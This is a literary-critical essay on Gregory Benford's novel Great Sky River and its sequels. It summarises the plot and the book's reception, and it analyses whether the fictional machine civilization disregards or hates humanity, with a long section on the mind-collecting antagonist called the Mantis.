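# Gregory Benford's Great Sky River (1987) and its machine civilization

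## The author, the series and the story

*Great Sky River* is a science fiction novel by the American astrophysicist Gregory Benford, which Bantam Spectra published in December 1987. It is the third of six books in his Galactic Center Saga. The novel is set on Snowglade, a planet near the black hole at the centre of the galaxy, where a civilization of intelligent machines, which the humans call mechs, has driven out the human settlers and dried the climate to suit itself. A few hundred people survive in clans named after chess pieces. The book follows one of them, Killeen of Family Bishop, and his son Toby from the loss of their home to their escape from the planet.

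### Benford and the Galactic Center Saga

Benford, born in Alabama in 1941, worked as a physicist for most of his writing career. He received his doctorate from the University of California, San Diego, in 1967, worked at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, and moved to the University of California, Irvine, in 1971. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Benford, Gregory*, he became a full professor there in 1979 and stayed until 2006, when he left to join a biotechnology company that studies ageing. His best-known novel, *Timescape* (1980), about scientists who try to send a warning into the past, won the Nebula, the annual award of the Science Fiction Writers of America.

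The saga runs from *In the Ocean of Night* (1977) to *Sailing Bright Eternity* (1995), and Benford never planned it as a series. He describes how it grew in a 1997 autobiographical essay, part of the reference entry *Benford, Gregory 1941-*. In 1984 the radio astronomer Mark Morris showed him a new map of the galactic centre, with a bright arch more than a hundred light years long, made of filaments each about one light year wide. Benford first thought that it looked artificial, and he decided to set at least one more book there. He also worked out a natural explanation, in which electric currents make the filaments glow much as they do in a neon tube. His paper came out in the *Astrophysical Journal* in 1988, and West, in *The Galactic Center Companion by Gregory Benford*, lists it among the contents of Benford's 2014 guide to the series. Benford was therefore publishing research on the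 setting of *Great Sky River* in the same years that he was writing about it in fiction.

The first two books have a different hero, Nigel Walmsley, a British astronaut who finds traces of a machine civilization in the solar system. In *Across the Sea of Suns* (1984), he travels to nearby stars and sees what the machines have done to other living worlds. His story runs from 1999 to 2061, according to the abstract of *Galactic Center Two*, a chapter in George Slusser's 2014 study of Benford. He then doesn't appear again until near the end of the series.

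Benford changed protagonists because he wanted to write about the galactic centre and about very long stretches of time, and he "couldn't get Walmsley around to see and live enough". Radiation near the core would kill an unshielded person within hours, and Benford writes in his essay that he therefore made the people of Snowglade "huge and armored". He kept their size from the reader until the end of the series, when they meet Walmsley and take him for a dwarf. The title, he explains, refers to an ancient Indian name for the Milky Way.

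Sources disagree about how far ahead the story jumps. *If Homer Were to Write Science Fiction*, a Los Angeles Times review from December 1987, puts it at several thousand years. The novelist Larry Niven, in Reason's *Horror Stories for Bright People*, puts it at tens of thousands. Kleiner (2019), in *The Great Sky River Trilogy by Gregory Benford*, dates the action more than 28,000 years from now, while the publisher's blurb on BingeBooks' *Great Sky River* page gives "nearly 100,000 years" since first contact with the machines. Drazul (2020), in *Book Review*, takes a figure of 35,000 years after *Across the Sea of Suns* from a timeline in the back of the book. Drazul's figure is probably the most reliable, because it comes from the book itself and is consistent with the 36,000 years or more that West gives for the whole series. The blurb's figure is hard to reconcile with any of the others.

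The same timeline describes what happened during the gap. The survivors of the second book reached the central region of the galaxy, where expeditions from Earth joined them. Their descendants flourished for thousands of years, until the mechs noticed them and began to wear them down in a long war. According to the Los Angeles Times review, the machines took about a thousand years to seize the planet Snowglade from its colonists.

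In Niven's summary of the series' history, various organic species built artificial intelligences that could copy themselves. Those species then destroyed themselves, and the machines, or mechs, carried on. Walmsley calls them "evolved adding machines", heirs to the ruins of earlier societies. Benford means "evolved" literally. He thinks a machine that can reproduce comes under natural selection, as an animal does, and that machine parasites, predators and prey will appear in time. He told Ward, in *Gregory Benford Interview* (2019), that machine intelligence dominates his galaxy because machines last longer than living things. The machines wipe out organic civilizations wherever they find them, but life keeps arising elsewhere, so the war has no end. Humans arrive late in this history. They did not build the mechs, and nobody on Snowglade ever controlled them, which sets the book apart from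 the many stories about robots that turn on their makers. It is closer to Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories of the 1960s, about alien machines that hate organic life, and *Man Against Machine* (Brown, 2018) places it in that line.

### The story

The book opens with Killeen's nightmare. He walks through the burning ruins of the Bishops' Citadel, the fortified city where he grew up, and calls for his father, Abraham. He finds the body of his wife, Veronica, whom a heat beam hit as he was carrying her, but he does not find Abraham. The attackers have "taken lives and selves and left nothing but emptied bodies", a phrase whose full meaning becomes clear only later. Then his friend Cermo-the-Slow wakes him. Six years have passed since the Citadel fell, in what the Family calls the Calamity, and Killeen has been dosing himself with alcohol and a device called a stim-plug, which brings the dream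 back.

In the opening chapter, 278 Bishops are left (Kleiner rounds this down to two hundred). They spend their nights in Troughs, the mechs' supply depots, where they eat slop meant for partly organic machines and steal parts to mend their armour. Implants and powered suits let them run and leap across country. Killeen sees a map of his surroundings projected on his right retina, though he only vaguely understands how it works. His detectors report a nearby mech to him as a smell, because people remember scents better than data. The Bishops use machinery far beyond ours but understand almost none of it, and Drazul calls them "cybernetic cavemen". Niven notes that they have voted to switch off their sex drives because they need all their energy for running.

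Their Captain is Fanny, an old woman who knows more about fighting mechs than anyone else in the Family. She has put Killeen at the head of the march for the first time, against his wishes, when something begins to follow them. On his display it looks big and then small, slow and then fast. Killeen wants to act as though they have not seen it, because he thinks that if they shoot now and miss, it will come back with better equipment and they will not see it at all. Fanny agrees, so long as it is an ordinary Marauder, the Bishops' word for the mechs that hunt or fight them, but it is not one. A rock face suddenly appears on a bare stretch of hillside, and Fanny falls. Killeen fires back and hits something, then watches the rock dissolve into a shimmering city and turn to stone again. The pursuer is feeding him false images. He remembers that Fanny once told them of a mech that could do this,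 which she called the Mantis.

Fanny is "suredead", which means that her Family cannot preserve her mind. Normally a Family on Snowglade saves a dead member's memories and personality on a chip, which a living member carries in his or her body. This recording, called an Aspect, can talk to its carrier, who calls it up for its knowledge. It is eager to be called up because it can then feel the world again for a while. A Face is a more limited recording, good for a skill or two. Suredeath rules out both because, as Niven explains it, the hunting machine scans the victim's whole mind in a flash and destroys the nervous system as it does so. The Bishops have therefore lost Fanny's lifetime of experience with mechs just when a mech that only she had seen before is after them.

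Brown gives the fullest account of what follows. The Bishops shelter in a Trough and choose a new Captain, the sour but capable Ledroff. Killeen might have stood a chance, but he gets drunk and misses the vote. Then a gang of navvys, simple worker mechs that do not normally attack anyone, attacks the Bishops. Killeen destroys the Crafter, a larger machine that is directing the navvys. One of his Aspects, a fussy and arrogant man named Arthur, helps him read the Crafter's memory, where he finds records of a green region nearby. Kleiner attributes the greenery to an asteroid that fell there and left a swamp, which the humans call a Splash.

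On the march towards it, the Bishops wreck a mech factory and meet survivors of Family Rook. During the reunion the Mantis strikes again, killing dozens and injuring Toby. Travelling with the Rooks is Shibo, the last of Family Knight, who moves with the help of an exoskeleton. She brings the Mantis down with a weapon she designed. Despite this apparent victory, the Mantis survives the loss of one body because it is an anthology intelligence, a mind spread over several machines.

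In the green country Killeen and Shibo draw close. One night, while they are on watch, a magnetic storm gathers and a being of pure energy speaks to Killeen from it. The being orbits the black hole, which Killeen's people call the Eater. It tells him not to build a Citadel but to ask for the *Argo*, then fades without explaining what the *Argo* is. Kleiner says the message comes from Abraham, the father whose body Killeen never found. More fighting follows, and a cloud of tiny machines working on the planet's climate accidentally engulfs the travellers. In another attack by navvys, Toby loses the use of his legs and Killeen the use of an arm.

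They come to a settlement. Hatchet, the Captain of Family King, has built a crude Citadel of mud huts in the Splash and named it Metropolis. It stands only because he has made a bargain with the Mantis, which protects it in return for raids on other mechs. Hatchet wants Killeen for the next raid because Killeen carries a Face called Bud who can translate between humans and machines. Killeen does not trust him, but agrees on condition that Shibo comes and that Toby does too, since the target may have the technology to heal the boy's legs.

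Brown stops there to avoid giving away the ending, so the rest of this summary relies on Kleiner. The Mantis reappears with a grotesque copy it has made of Fanny. Killeen shoots both the copy and Hatchet, and discovers that Hatchet had been the Mantis's tool. With the Mantis's help, the humans recover the *Argo*, which turns out to be a starship, and Killeen destroys the Mantis before they leave Snowglade for good. The Los Angeles Times reviewer was more cautious, writing that the humans outwit the Mantis and "perhaps even destroy" it, and the Mantis does return two books later, in *Furious Gulf*.

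### Reception

The novel earned a Nebula nomination for best novel, which SFWA's *Great Sky River* page lists under 1988. The warmest early review appeared in the Los Angeles Times. Its reviewer thought the book set "new standards for hard science fiction", the branch of the genre that tries to keep to known science, and ranked Benford with Gene Wolfe and Ursula Le Guin. The reviewer also read the book as a reworking of Homer. In the eleventh book of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus pours out wine and blood to summon the ghosts of dead heroes and asks them the way home, and Killeen's people summon Aspects for much the same purpose. The reviewer also finds counterparts to the Cyclops, the Lotus Eaters, garrulous old Nestor and the dog Argos, and leaves readers to find the rest. The comparison with the ghosts is a good one because the Aspects also hunger for a taste of life and have information that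 the living need.

Thirty years after the novel was published, Brown counted it among the best science fiction ever written. He admired the strangeness of the mechs and the character of Killeen, a traumatized drinker who slowly becomes a hero. Keith Ferrell, in *Benford, Gregory Albert*, credits the book with raising the standard for portrayals of alien intelligence.

Christian Sauvé disagreed with nearly all of this. In *The Galactic Center Series, Gregory Benford*, his 2000 review of the whole series, he called the third volume "a major, major let down". He described it as a stock chase through a ruined world, familiar from *Mad Max* or *Terminator 2*, among people who speak "a barely understandable dialect of English". He also complained that only an attentive reader could connect it to the two books before it.

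The last point is fair. Nicoll, in *By the Light of That Ship in the Sky*, also recalls that the link became explicit only some volumes later. It may not be a fault, though, since Niven recommended the first three books as independent novels that can be read in any order. The charge about the dialect seems overstated, judging by the opening chapter. The Bishops say "yeasay" for yes and "naysay" for no, and clip their words, but the narration is in ordinary English. As for the familiar plot, *Terminator 2* came out four years after the novel. The chase story is an old form, however, and Sauvé is not alone in finding the plotting creaky. A LibraryThing reader who otherwise recommends the book objects to the mysterious messages that periodically "reset the plot", and traces the device back to the pulp magazines of the 1930s.

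## Do the mechs disregard humanity or hate it?

When the novel opens, the mechs have almost finished off the humans of Snowglade, and readers explain this in two ways. The disregard reading is that the mechs are pursuing plans in which human interests count for nothing, so people die as a by-product or are killed as a nuisance. The hostility reading is that the mechs set out to destroy organic life as such. The difference matters to the Bishops as much as to critics, because as refugees they can hope to hide from mechs that don't care about them.

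### Machines with other business

The best scene for disregard is in the opening chapters, which BingeBooks prints. The Bishops, fleeing an unknown pursuer, cut straight through a working factory complex. Navvys scuttle away from Killeen's shadow, clacking with irritation. The factory mechs jerk to a halt and pull their arms into their dented aluminium shells, which is their only defence. The Bishops ignore them, but know that if they stay long, these slow-thinking machines will send out a call that brings Lancers or something worse. Killeen wonders whether their pursuer is a Lancer that the Family brought on itself with a small theft a few days earlier.

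In all of this, the mechs respond to intrusion, as a burglar alarm does. If they hated people, their factory workers would presumably call for help at first sight of them or carry some means of hurting them, but they do neither. Killeen's worst childhood memory fits the same pattern, because the Rattler that chased him had happened on him and his father looting a remote field station for parts. Three men and a woman blew it up when it was two steps away from him.

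The Families seem to understand their position in this way too. According to a reader named Chris on Goodreads' *Great Sky River* page, they keep their raids modest so as not to show up as a statistical anomaly to the higher minds that run the planet. Niven writes in Reason that hunting humans is "not of high priority" for the mechs, and adds that the mech cities raid each other. Those raids give the armed mechs another job, guarding their city against rival machines, though a human thief would see no difference between such a guard and a mech built to hunt humans.

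In a passage quoted in a Goodreads review, the narrator looks back at Snowglade as a dried husk whose ice the mechs have buried and whose plains they have cooled, but doesn't explain why they did it. Reviewers do offer reasons. Niven writes that the machines dislike wet worlds, and Kleiner and the Los Angeles Times reviewer both think that a cold, arid planet simply suits them better. Only one account, by a Goodreads reader in 2024, suggests malice. That reader writes that the mechs removed the water both because it helps rust form and because humans need it. If the second motive is really in the book, the mechs dried out the planet partly to harm humans.

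It would have been a very slow one. Early in the chase, Killeen passes tread marks in the clay that could be a century old, because so little rain has fallen since. The Citadel fell only six years before, so people lived behind their walls for generations while the planet dried out, and they still had green public gardens when the attack came. Avoiding rust is reason enough for machines to want a dry world, and that explanation fits the dates better.

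The clearest case of disregard in the novel is the cloud of climate mechs that engulfs the travellers. Brown says it is "not an attack". The cloud's task has nothing to do with the Families, but it still endangers their lives.

Put in order, these scenes suggest how machines without ill will could bring a people close to extinction. The mechs cool and dry Snowglade for their own purposes. The humans can no longer live off the land, so they steal food and parts from the machines. Armed mechs respond to the thefts and kill some of the thieves. The survivors are poorer and more exposed, so they depend more on stealing, which gives the mechs more reason to clear them out.

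Benford shows the mechs remaking the planet, humans stealing from them, and alarm calls bringing the Lancers. The link between drought and theft is weaker. Killeen's father was already taking him out to steal when the Citadel stood and had gardens, and they were after chip parts, not food. The biggest gap is why the mechs went from shooting thieves to levelling a city. Nobody in the opening chapters explains why they attacked the Citadel. In a long Goodreads review, Stephen Case says that the machines destroyed the human cities as one would clear an infestation, and that they now hunt the survivors haphazardly, like the last few cockroaches. This is plausible, but it is Case's explanation, and a reader who thinks the mechs are hostile to humanity could attribute the attack to hatred instead.

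Nearly everyone who describes the book compares its humans to pests. Brown and the Los Angeles Times reviewer both call them vermin, and the book description on Risingshadow gives them "about the same status that cockroaches do today in Manhattan". In the opening chapters of the next volume, available on BingeBooks' *Tides of Light* page, Benford's narrator calls the Bishops "rats in the walls" of a machine civilization. The comparison only partly supports the idea that the mechs disregard humanity, because people ignore a rat only until it gets into the pantry, and then they want every rat in the building dead. They can put down poison without hating rats, and it also kills the ones that never went near the pantry.

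### The ruined Citadel and the hunters

Pest control is a weak explanation for the mechs' attacks because they did far more than chasing off thieves would require. The Citadel had a central library, a senate with alabaster galleries and a dome a kilometre high. The mechs pounded the walls until even the foundations gave way. Fanny is sure that they left nobody alive, and when Killeen runs, mechs are still moving through the ruins, some of them towards him. The other Families fared no better. Drazul speaks of Citadels in the plural, and the Rooks and Shibo are refugees too.

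The Marauders also support the hostility reading. The humans have separate names for Lancers, Snouts and Rattlers, and they know the habits of each well enough that Killeen can tell when a pursuer isn't making a typical Marauder manoeuvre. The Rattler that chased him as a boy was already an old model, and Fanny was fighting the rarer and deadlier kinds before he was born. Several fixed designs, in service for decades, suggest a standing force, and some of them do more than answer alarms. On the morning the story begins, Ledroff sees a Snout approaching the Bishops' sleeping place and assumes it is coming for supplies. But a few pages later Killeen mentions "that same old Snout" which has been following the Family for days, and a machine that only needed to refuel would not do that.

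Short descriptions of the series mostly support the view that the mechs hate humanity. According to the Goodreads synopsis, the mechs evolved to see all biological civilization as "unstable and dangerous". Kirkus Reviews, in its 1994 review of *Furious Gulf*, describes them as "determined to exterminate all organic life". Publishers Weekly, in *Books by Gregory Benford and Complete Book Reviews*, calls them genocidal, and Hachette UK's page for *Sailing Bright Eternity* describes them as "dedicated to total annihilation". These descriptions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all but the first are about later volumes, each in a line or so, and the last is a publisher's sales copy. Case, who wrote at length about the 1987 book, concluded instead that its machines are not consciously seeking humans out for extermination.

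The Goodreads synopsis is the most interesting of them because it gives the mechs a reason. A machine that destroys civilizations because it thinks they are dangerous is taking a precaution, which is different from hating life. In *Across the Sea of Suns*, the volume before *Great Sky River*, for example, machines bombarded an advanced civilization on the planet Isis and left a sentinel in orbit. The survivors rebuilt their bodies so that they could send radio signals with living organs. The sentinel ignores them because it reacts only to high technology. If it wanted to destroy life, it would have killed them too. If the mechs on Snowglade act for the same reason, their real target would be the Citadels' workshops and libraries, though the opening of the 1987 novel neither confirms nor rules this out.

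Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers are a simpler example of hostility. An ancient race built them as a weapon for a war, and long after that race died out they still destroy every living thing they find, because that is their purpose. SF Encyclopedia's Benford entry refers readers to its article on Berserkers. Brown makes the same link but also calls the humans "insignificant vermin" to the mechs, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison. No living thing is insignificant to a Berserker, which would hunt down even a man hiding in a cave. The mechs of Snowglade run factories, rob each other and adjust the climate to suit themselves. If every human on the planet vanished, they would carry on almost as before, whereas a Berserker would have to leave and look for something else to kill. Brown's wording allows for a variation as large as Benford's, since he says that authors have used Saberhagen's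 idea in many variations.

### What happens to people who keep out of the way

The two readings differ on whether the mechs want to kill humans or kill them only in pursuit of other goals. One test is how they treat people who don't bother them. If the mechs are hostile, they should seek out even a group that steals nothing and settles where no machine wants to build. If they merely disregard humans, they should leave such a group alone, apart from accidents like the climate cloud.

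It is barely possible on Snowglade to test whether the mechs would leave alone people who bother nobody, because the mechs have changed the whole planet and most of the food is in their depots. The closest case is Metropolis, which is poor and stands in a swamp where machines would risk rusting. Even so, it needs the Mantis's protection, which implies that other mechs would attack without it. This is real evidence of hostility, but it isn't decisive, because the residents carry out raids in exchange for their safety and so can hardly count as people who bother nobody.

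Other evidence favours disregard. Killeen plans to ignore the pursuer partly because he hopes it is only checking its equipment and will then go away. Fanny doesn't find this absurd, so evidently even the hunters sometimes have other tasks. The length of the war also suggests disregard. If the machines really took a thousand years to win Snowglade, they were in no hurry. A civilization that dominated the galactic centre could surely have killed a few human colonists sooner if it had badly wanted to.

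In the 1987 book, disregard seems to describe the mechs in general better than hatred does, but killing that is a drain on resources for one machine can be the goal of another. A city council that hires a ratcatcher may have no feelings about rats, but the ratcatcher spends all day trying to kill them. Similarly, a Lancer that answers a factory's call is presumably trying to kill the people it finds there, whatever the minds that designed it think of humanity. Killeen can't tell disregard from hatred, but they would differ in what could make the killing stop. Machines that treat humans as a nuisance should give up once the hunt uses more resources than the thefts take, while machines that object to humans existing would have no such limit.

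### What the sequels add

The opening of *Tides of Light* (1989) shows how hard it is to read a machine's motives. As the *Argo* approaches a new star, what looks like an armed mech ship has kept pace with it for over a week without firing. Ling, the Aspect of an old starship captain, believes the ship isn't interested in Killeen. Killeen worries that it could attack on command and sends a crewwoman named Gianini to disable it. She finds that something else has already attacked it and ruined its weapons, leaving only its engines and main mind working. It hadn't fired because it couldn't, not because it was patient or indifferent. Gianini then dies in a burst of electrical energy, which the crew blames on a booby trap on the machine's mind.

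Machines aren't the only beings in these books that disregard humans. In Kleiner's summary of *Tides of Light*, the Myriapodia, huge insect-like creatures that are part animal and part machine, melt the interior of an inhabited planet to mine its metal. They regard the humans who live there as "Noughts". The Myriapodia are at war with the mechs, but they treat this planet as the mechs treated Snowglade.

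The mechs finally speak for themselves in *Furious Gulf* (1994). In a scene on BingeBooks' page for the novel, several machine minds scattered across the galaxy argue about what to do with humans approaching its centre. One calls the humans irrelevant debris. Another calls them vermin and complains that they still communicate "linearly". But the minds also say they have eradicated humans almost everywhere, and that their long deliberations require them to complete this "ancient task". When one objects that the very old policy deserves another look, the reply is that humans are nearly extinct and the mechs should continue.

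This is strong evidence that extermination is a policy and not just a side effect, though it doesn't sound much like hatred. The mechs treat extermination as a task they haven't finished, and at least one of them would be willing to reconsider it, which no Berserker could do. The discussion also shows some fear. According to their most reliable records, humans may carry information harmful to mechs, and something in the mechs' deep programming prevents them from identifying it. They decide to proceed cautiously and set a trap.

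The same conversation settles an argument about the Marauders, at least for the later series. The mechs do build machines specifically to hunt people, which one mind calls "the usual primate-hunter units". It suggests letting these units do some minor damage to the humans because the units, as lower forms, need a "reward structure". The hunters get something out of hurting people, and their superiors arrange it that way. This is close to the council and its ratcatcher, and ordinary mechs care even less than the council does. A few pages later, the narrator remarks that most mechs never paid the Families any special attention.

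*Sailing Bright Eternity* (1995) traces the same indifference much further back in time. On BingeBooks' page for the novel, Toby asks the aged Nigel Walmsley about the great days when humans supposedly ruled the galactic centre. Walmsley replies that there were none, and that humans were rats in the wall then too, "just a higher class of rat". There were a few spells of cooperation, but the mechs tolerated people at best and swatted any they noticed. In the book's prologue, machines treat other machines no better. Herds of thin, sail-like machines, which Benford compares to plankton, graze on light near the black hole until a larger machine swoops down and shreds them for their metal. It has nothing against them, and it takes no notice of their cries or their fear.

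But this last novel also gives the mechs a specific reason to hunt the Bishops. Toby reflects that mechs mostly didn't care about humans and that it is unusual for them to spend so much energy on vermin, but this time they are clearly after him in particular. The synopsis on the same page explains that Toby, Killeen and Abraham each carry part of a secret that can destroy the mechs, and that none of them knows it. The Kirkus review of *Sailing Bright Eternity* describes the secret as a set of infectious computer codes, hidden in the family's genes, which kill mechs by giving them intense pleasure. Mechs that kill the carriers are defending themselves, a motive that neither disregard nor hatred of life describes very well.

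Whether this changes the meaning of the 1987 book depends on when the mechs began to suspect. In *Furious Gulf*, they say that earlier events "on two separate planets" have pointed to some special role for these humans. The two planets are presumably Snowglade and the one in *Tides of Light*. If so, their interest in the Bishops grew out of events in those novels and can't explain why they destroyed the Citadel before the story began. Their older records about dangerous information could explain that attack, since these concern humans in general. But Kleiner's summary of the 1987 plot contains no such secret, and Benford wrote the series without a plan, so he may well have thought of it later. The secret looks like a new motive for a new hunt, in a world where most machines still don't care about humans.

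Some readers still resented it. Case had already felt let down by the end of *Great Sky River*, when people turned out to be "quite special and central" after half a book in an indifferent universe. On Goodreads, Steve King makes a similar complaint about the final volume, *Sailing Bright Eternity*. He had liked the idea that humans were bit players in a much bigger galaxy, and he thought the ending made a mockery of it by revealing that godlike beings had arranged the whole story around them.

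## The Mantis, a machine that takes an interest in people

*Great Sky River* disappointed Case above all because of its main antagonist, the Mantis, a machine that can't leave people alone. On Goodreads, he describes it as "herding and harvesting" the last humans. Another reader there counts it among the best villains in science fiction.

In Hachette's description of the novel, Killeen wonders why the Mantis bothers with "such elaborate variations on slaughter" when one blast would finish off mankind. The Mantis collects human minds and makes art from them and from human bodies, so a blast would destroy what it wants. A mech can therefore regard people in a third way, as material, which makes them no safer.

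### How it hunts

The Mantis has no single body to kill, and the parts of its anthology intelligence can differ in age and memory. When Shibo brings it down, the humans believe it is dead because they think of it as a kind of animal. The Mantis is also hard to draw. Dixon (2005) uses the term "anthology intelligence" in his caption to an unused cover sketch for the novel, but the sketch shows one huge machine with segmented eyes. Benford describes a much grander mind of this kind in *Furious Gulf*, in the scene that BingeBooks prints. For that mind, the boundary between itself and others is only a convention, and the selves inside it have no need to preserve themselves.

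The Mantis also gets other mechs to work for it. Brown mentions a Rattler that behaves oddly and the navvys that attack the travellers. The Bishops survive by knowing how each kind of mech behaves, so this is worse for them than being outnumbered. A normally harmless worker may now shoot at them.

The Los Angeles Times reviewer and Case both write that the Mantis herds the survivors, and the plot supports this in a way neither explains. The Bishops head for the green country because Killeen finds it in the memory of the Crafter, the machine that led the first gang of navvys. If the Crafter was working for the Mantis, as the later navvys were, then the Bishops followed directions from one of its servants to a settlement under its protection. No account of the book says that the Mantis planted the map, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had not.

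The Mantis's most frightening skill is getting inside people's senses. In *Himmelsfluss*, the German edition of the novel, Killeen describes how hunter mechs do this. They see the Family's mapping gear, which only Killeen carries, as a bright green spot. They bounce deep hooting signals off it to find its direction, then hoot louder and send something through the gear into the carrier's head. According to rumour, the carrier always dies first.

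The humans' equipment seems to have a defence like a combination lock. In the English text on BingeBooks, Killeen guesses that the Mantis used a combination that worked on Fanny and is now trying others to find his and Jocelyn's. Orange sparks in his right eye warn him that something is probing for a way in. Once inside, the Mantis edits what the victim sees, removing itself. It can also call up images from the past and push them into a person's head too fast for him to tell what is real.

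If the rumour about mapping gear were true, Killeen should have fallen first. The Mantis hit Fanny instead, which Jocelyn blames on Fanny's old equipment. That may be the whole explanation, but a machine that collects minds would also have had reason to choose an old woman with a lifetime of stories, and we later learn that the Mantis kept her.

Fanny had left the Bishops one defence, a teaching story about how some Bishops learned to see through the mechs' illusions during the Calamity. Killeen remembers it just in time. He clenches his teeth, once long and once short, which strengthens the red in his vision and removes the blue. Then he jerks his head and looks out of the corner of his eye. A crooked shape covered in glowing worms flickers among the stone slabs and disappears whenever he looks straight at it. Fanny's story implies that the Mantis, or something with the same skill, took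 part in the attack on the Citadel.

### What suredeath takes

Suredeath gives the Mantis the victim's memories and personality and leaves the Family with only a body. In a passage quoted by a Goodreads reviewer, the narrator says that such a death diminishes the Family more than "three or even four to the ordinary death". The narrator reasons that an ordinary death is a tragedy for the person who dies but need not hurt the survivors so deeply, because an Aspect remains. Over centuries the Families have built their way of grieving around these recordings, so suredeath also deprives them of their usual consolation.

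The Mantis isn't the only mech that records people before killing them. Niven attributes suredeath to hunter machines in general, and in Killeen's nightmare the mechs do the same to the whole Citadel. In *Furious Gulf*, when the machine minds discuss exterminating the last humans, one of them worries about losing the information they carry. The reply is "archive them first." The idea is evidently acceptable in mech society, at least by that book. The Mantis differs from other mechs in what it does with the recordings.

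Hachette's copy calls the Mantis's collection a "museum of living ghosts". The phrase describes the inside of Killeen's head almost as well, because he also carries dead people, called Aspects, and puts them away when they annoy him. This makes the Mantis's collecting uncomfortably close to an ordinary human custom. The two practices differ mostly in what the recordings are for. An Aspect stays among its own descendants, who need its advice and, in principle at least, honour it. The Mantis takes minds from people who resist by every means they have, and it owes them nothing afterwards.

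### The bargain with Hatchet

Two accounts suggest that the humans don't know at first whom they are dealing with when Hatchet trades raids for protection. Kirkus Reviews (1987) and Kleiner both say that Hatchet built his settlement with the help of a renegade machine, and mention the Mantis only afterwards. In the Kirkus account, Killeen discovers that the Mantis has been controlling Hatchet all along.

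The bargain makes sense only if the machines are rivals, since a mech with free access to its civilization's factories would hardly need human burglars. Brown explains that the Mantis has rebelled against the other mechs' collective consciousness. He doesn't say why it uses humans for its thefts, but human thieves would attract less suspicion. Mechs are used to people stealing parts from their factories and would treat another human raid as the usual trouble with vermin, whereas a raid by the Mantis might lead them to retaliate against it.

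According to the Kirkus review, however, the mechs developed specialized killers like the Mantis in retaliation for human raids, which would make it an official hunter. Both accounts can be true if the Mantis began as a hunter and later started acting on its own. The remark in *Furious Gulf* that hunting units need some reward for hurting humans suggests how this could have happened, since a machine built to enjoy its prey might come to care more about the prey than about its orders. But Benford wrote that scene seven years later and may not have had this explanation in mind.

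The Mantis is something like a gamekeeper to the people of Metropolis. A gamekeeper really does want his pheasants to thrive. He feeds them through the winter and shoots the foxes so that there will be birds to shoot in the autumn. Metropolis is the safest human settlement left on Snowglade for much the same reason. This also makes sense of the strange advice Killeen received from the being from the black hole, not to build a Citadel, since a Citadel kept safe for this purpose would be a pen.

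### The lair

The raid leads the humans into the place where the Mantis keeps its art. Drazul compares these scenes to the paintings of H. R. Giger, the Swiss artist behind the creature in *Alien*, who blended human and animal bodies with machinery. Kirkus describes "art forms" made from the personalities that the Mantis absorbs. The Mantis therefore uses both flesh and recorded minds, and its worst pieces presumably combine them. West calls its art across the series "still-living", which matters because a living sculpture may be able to suffer.

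The Bishops recognize one piece, the remade Fanny. Kleiner calls it a grotesque reconstruction and says the Mantis forces Hatchet into a sexual act with it. Killeen shoots both Hatchet and the reconstruction. According to Kleiner, he learns only afterward that Hatchet was a "manmech", a tool of the Mantis. If that order is right, Killeen fired to stop what he saw, not to execute a traitor. He had followed Fanny for years and would have done anything to avoid disappointing her.

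It is less clear whether he frees her. The Mantis made the copy from what it took when she died, and since its mind is spread over several machines, it could have kept the original recording elsewhere. Until this point, suredeath seemed the worst thing that could happen to a Bishop because it left nothing of the person. In the lair, Killeen learns that the Mantis keeps something of those who die this way.

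The Mantis also explains itself to its visitors. The third part of the novel, "The Dreaming Vertebrates", takes its title from a speech that Dirk Grobbelaar quotes on Goodreads and that is almost certainly the Mantis's: "You are the dreaming vertebrates. A curious subphylum, to be precise." The speaker adds that humans are now quite rare, and that some of its portions, "old almost beyond measure", remember when there were many. It sounds like a naturalist describing a specimen, with a trace of regret that the species has become scarce, although the speaker's own civilization caused the decline.

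The Mantis plainly has no sense of how its work looks to the kind of creature it uses as material. According to another Goodreads review, from 2024, the Mantis's description of its "project" makes it glaringly obvious how little a machine knows about art. That conclusion may be too quick, because human artists have always used animal bodies, in ivory carving, parchment and sable brushes, and nobody takes this as proof that they didn't understand beauty.

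### Who outwits whom

The Los Angeles Times reviewer thinks this kind of blindness decides the outcome. Killeen's father taught him that "Thing about aliens is, they're alien," and the reviewer calls this the key to the humans' salvation, because the machines' "essential alienness" finally lets a remnant of humanity outwit the Mantis. David Gullen, a novelist who reviewed the book on Goodreads, similarly praises its account of a machine intelligence that struggles and fails to understand organic life.

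The claim is only partly convincing. For most of the book, the machines' alienness hurts the humans. The humans assume that one body means one life, so they wrongly believe they have killed the Mantis, and more of them are hurt as a result. Fanny's trick with the red light does work, but it depends on an understanding of the enemy that people gained by studying how the illusions fool the human eye.

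The humans also get too much help at the end for their escape to count as a victory of wits alone. Killeen learns about the *Argo* from the being at the black hole, which Kirkus describes as powerful enough to daunt even the Mantis. Kleiner says that the Mantis itself helps to recover the ship. According to Kirkus, the Mantis is "content to let them go" because enough people want to stay in the new Citadel to supply it with victims. If so, the escape was hardly a defeat for the Mantis, since it gave up a few difficult specimens and kept the rest.

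Kleiner's version, in which Killeen destroys the Mantis before leaving, is hard to reconcile with this. Perhaps both are right, and the Mantis agreed to the departure and then lost another body to Killeen. He certainly didn't destroy all of it, because it returns in *Furious Gulf* and shoots down Quath, one of the insect-like Myriapodia, who has by then become the Bishops' companion. The reviewer was right to say "perhaps", because a report that somebody has killed an anthology intelligence can only mean that they killed the parts of it that were there.

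The Mantis's interest in people explains the humans' escape better than its alienness does. An ordinary Marauder would have kept shooting until they were all dead, but the Mantis wanted some of them alive, so they could bargain with it. Hatchet got his walls that way. The Bishops got their ship the same way, though the Mantis had first killed dozens of Bishops and Rooks in an attack.

### What the Mantis wants

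Benford returned to the question in *A Hunger for the Infinite* (1999), a novella for Robert Silverberg's anthology *Far Horizons*. It is about the Mantis and the decline of humanity, which begins in the year 3600. A group of human pilots has reached the centre of the galaxy and wants to destroy something, anything, that matters to the mechs, but one man, Paris, has other plans.

Here Benford tries to write from a mech's point of view. West admired the attempt because it treats the mech as a truly alien form of life, whose thinking isn't linear like a human's. Humans and mechs struggle to communicate at all. One machine mind in *Furious Gulf* despises humans for thinking differently, but West writes that the Mantis has a driving need to understand organic life and tries to do so by making art from living things. Silver, who reviewed the anthology, found the novella's treatment of art surprising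 because it looks at the role of art among Benford's machines as well as his organic beings.

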